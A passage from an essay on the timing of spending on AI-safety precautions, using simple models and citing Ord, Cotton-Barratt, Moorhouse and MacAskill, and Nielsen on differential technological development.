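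That seems reckless, because the first precautions usually do more good than later ones. One way to allow for this is to measure the benefit by the natural logarithm of the amount of protection. If the trustees spend a share *s* now, they have *s* units when the machine comes early and *s* + 100(1 − *s*), or 100 − 99*s*, when it comes late. (One unit is what the whole budget would buy today.) They want the largest possible value of

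*p* ln(*s*) + (1 − *p*) ln(100 − 99*s*).

At the best value of *s*, moving one more dollar from later to now makes no difference, so

*p* ÷ *s* = 99(1 − *p*) ÷ (100 − 99*s*),

which gives *s* = 100*p*/99, or about 1.01*p*. Trustees who think the machine is 65 per cent likely to come first should spend 66 per cent of the money now. At Bouchard's upper figure of 0.05 per cent, they should spend 0.05 per cent, or about 5,000 dollars.

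The factor of 100 barely affects the answer. If later money were 1,000 times as useful, the share would be 1.001*p*. The logarithm makes every doubling of protection worth the same, so the trustees gain about as much from the hundredfold improvement whether they save a lot or a little. The choice of formula also guarantees that they should hedge, because the logarithm makes having no protection infinitely bad. The trustees must therefore always spend something now, however unlikely the machine is.

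A less extreme choice is the square root, with which four times as much protection does twice as much good. The results are very different:

| Chance that the machine comes first | Spend now, constant returns | Spend now, square root | Spend now, logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Nothing | 3 cents | $5,050 |
| 10% | Nothing | $1,260 | $1.01 million |
| 65% | Nothing | $340,000 | $6.57 million |

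What other people have done also matters. Suppose somebody else has already bought as much protection as 100,000 dollars would buy today. Even with the logarithm, the trustees should then spend nothing now unless *p* is above about 1 per cent. If *p* is 65 per cent, they should still spend about 65 per cent of their budget now.

The case for waiting depends mostly on Bouchard's low probability, because a hundredfold advantage doesn't settle the matter by itself. If she is right, the trustees should save nearly all of their money under any of these assumptions. If the chance is 65 per cent, the answer depends on how quickly the benefits of extra protection fall off, which nobody has measured because the machine doesn't exist.

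Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives a more general argument for starting early. He expects more people to work on a danger as time passes, and each extra worker to achieve less than the one before. If the danger comes unexpectedly soon, few people will have worked on it, so each of them will have mattered more. He therefore thought people might be neglecting the possibility that AI would come soon. He considered this relatively unlikely, but if it happened, there would be no time to deal with it later.

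### Work that takes time

The example treats all preparation alike, but some kinds lose much less value than others when people do them early. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, distinguished these kinds in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay on risks that could destroy humanity's future. He observed that people foresee the distant future less clearly than the near future. Someone might spend ten years on one way of making AI safe and then learn that the danger lay elsewhere, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at that time was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

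But he also thought that some early work could be worth ten times as much as later work:

- **Changing direction.** If a whole field is heading the wrong way, it is better to find out before thousands of people join it.
- **Gaining skills and influence.** People who train early can use what they have learned for longer.
- **Growth.** An hour spent recruiting others might produce a hundred hours of work later on.

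Ord added a fourth reason to start early, which is that some tasks have many steps that people must do in order. For example, builders can't put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth. He was least certain about this reason, because examples from business suggested a lead time of only a couple of years.

Other tasks take much longer. In Mosca's inequality, which applies to encryption, the years needed to replace old equipment count as much as the years until the machine arrives. If a protective measure takes 15 years of consecutive steps and the machine is 20 years away, the trustees must start within five years. Even if their money later buys a hundred times as much, that won't help if they need time more than money.

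In 2014 Ord recommended putting more effort into choosing a direction, building skills and growing the field for the next decade, and more into specific research after that. The record of AI safety since then partly supports him. The 2015 mathematics of the off switch suffered from the nearsightedness he described, while the 2016 list of problems, which helped researchers choose what to work on, has lasted well. But learning from human feedback was also specific research, and it was useful within a few years. Ord allowed for such cases, since he thought some early research would help people choose a direction and attract others to the field.

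People can support preparing now without believing that advanced AI is close. LeCun wrote in 2016 that any risk of catastrophe from AI was at least a few decades away. In *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, Muehlhauser (2016) answered that this was probably right and that he and Bostrom had been saying so all along.

Bouchard's plan also works only if enough time passes between the science and the machine. Whittle's patent came 22 years before the first jet airliner carried passengers, so there was time to think about safety. There was much less time with nuclear fission, which chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938. Physicists in Chicago ran the first reactor four years later, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945. Anyone who had waited for the science before preparing for nuclear weapons would have had less than seven years, most of them under wartime secrecy.

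With AGI, the interval might be even shorter. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress within a few years. They accept that some problems can be left until more advanced AI can help solve them, but they expect others to require decisions that come in quick succession and are hard to reverse. They warn that by the time a danger is visible, it may be too late to prepare for it.

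Greg Colbourn, a critic of their paper, replied that it assumes people will be able to control such an AI, which nobody has shown to be possible. If he is right, leaving problems for a more advanced AI is an even worse plan. He wants governments to prevent anyone from building such an AI.

### Small chances of large losses

Richard Chappell, who brought up insurance in Bouchard's thread, argued there that we should ask whether AGI is likely enough to arrive soon to justify precautions, not simply whether it will. If investors lost their money in AI companies, that wouldn't show that the precautions had been unreasonable, just as a candidate's win doesn't show that a forecaster who gave them a 40 per cent chance made a mistake.

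Bouchard used alien probes as a counterexample to the idea that any credible danger deserves money. The astronomer Avi Loeb has suggested a 30 to 40 per cent chance that such probes have entered the solar system and threaten us. If the idea were right, she wrote, even someone who put the chance at 1 per cent would have to support research on defence against them. Mjreard answered that we have good reason from physics to think an alien invasion extremely unlikely, while nobody knows where progress in AI will stop.

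That answers the example but not the whole objection, since a precaution also has to work. In the worst case, where AGI would kill all 8 billion people, Bouchard's upper figure of 0.05 per cent gives 4 million expected deaths. If ten million dollars reduced that risk by one part in 10,000, it would save 400 lives on average, at 25,000 dollars each. If it reduced the risk by one part in a million, it would save four, at 2.5 million dollars each. Chappell's argument shows that the trustees can't dismiss the danger just because it is unlikely, but they still have to find a useful precaution to fund.

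Preparing now also uses money that could go to other causes. Mjreard thought a 10 per cent chance of AI transforming the world within the decade was enough to justify what effective altruists were spending on AI. Arepo, a commenter, disagreed, partly because the same money might have gone to nuclear disarmament. Another commenter, Denkenberger, who is associated with one of the organisations affected, said that several groups working on other global catastrophes had shrunk or switched almost entirely to AI. If the trustees decide to wait, they can spend some of the money on dangers that people already understand.

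### Changing which arrives first

So far the trustees have treated the machine's arrival as something they can't influence. One way to influence it is differential technological development, Bostrom's term for speeding up some technologies and holding back others. Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) quotes Bostrom's original 2002 proposal, which puts special weight on technologies that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Bostrom doubted that a ban could keep a commercially valuable technology away forever, but he thought people could change the order in which technologies arrive.

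Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in 2022 and described three ways one technology can reduce the risk from another. It can make the dangerous technology safer, as Curtiss's weakened bacteria did for genetic engineering. It can defend against the dangerous technology without changing it, as ML-KEM does against quantum computers. Or it can be a less risky substitute, as mirror molecules made by chemists might be for those made by living mirror cells.

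Suppose that without the trustees' money, the machine will arrive in 20 years and reliable protection in 25, leaving people exposed for five years. If the money brings the protection forward to year 18 without changing when the machine arrives, the protection will be ready two years before the machine. If the money instead pays for research that brings both forward by five years, the machine will arrive in year 15 and the protection in year 20, so people will still be exposed for five years, starting five years sooner.

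If preparation and basic research were the same activity, only the second result would be possible. Every dollar spent on safety would also bring the danger closer. The adviser's plan would then make little sense for trustees who fear the machine, because paying for the science would help somebody build it. They might do better to keep their money or pay for a campaign against the research.

The three kinds of technology above show that the two can differ, but it isn't always easy to tell which technologies are protective. Nielsen gives the example of a missile shield. A country with a good shield has less reason to fear retaliation, so it may be more tempted to strike first, even though the shield sounds purely defensive. Opinions about what is protective also change. In 2002 Bostrom himself recommended getting superintelligence early because it would help to protect people from dangerous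 nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would describe work on superintelligence as protective.

Nielsen admits that such examples make it tempting to give up on foresight and respond to problems as they come up. He suggests that funders instead ask a range of independent people whether a project reduces risk, and ask them again as circumstances change. The same approach would be sensible for the trustees, particularly for research like learning from human feedback, which can make a technology safer but also speed up its development.
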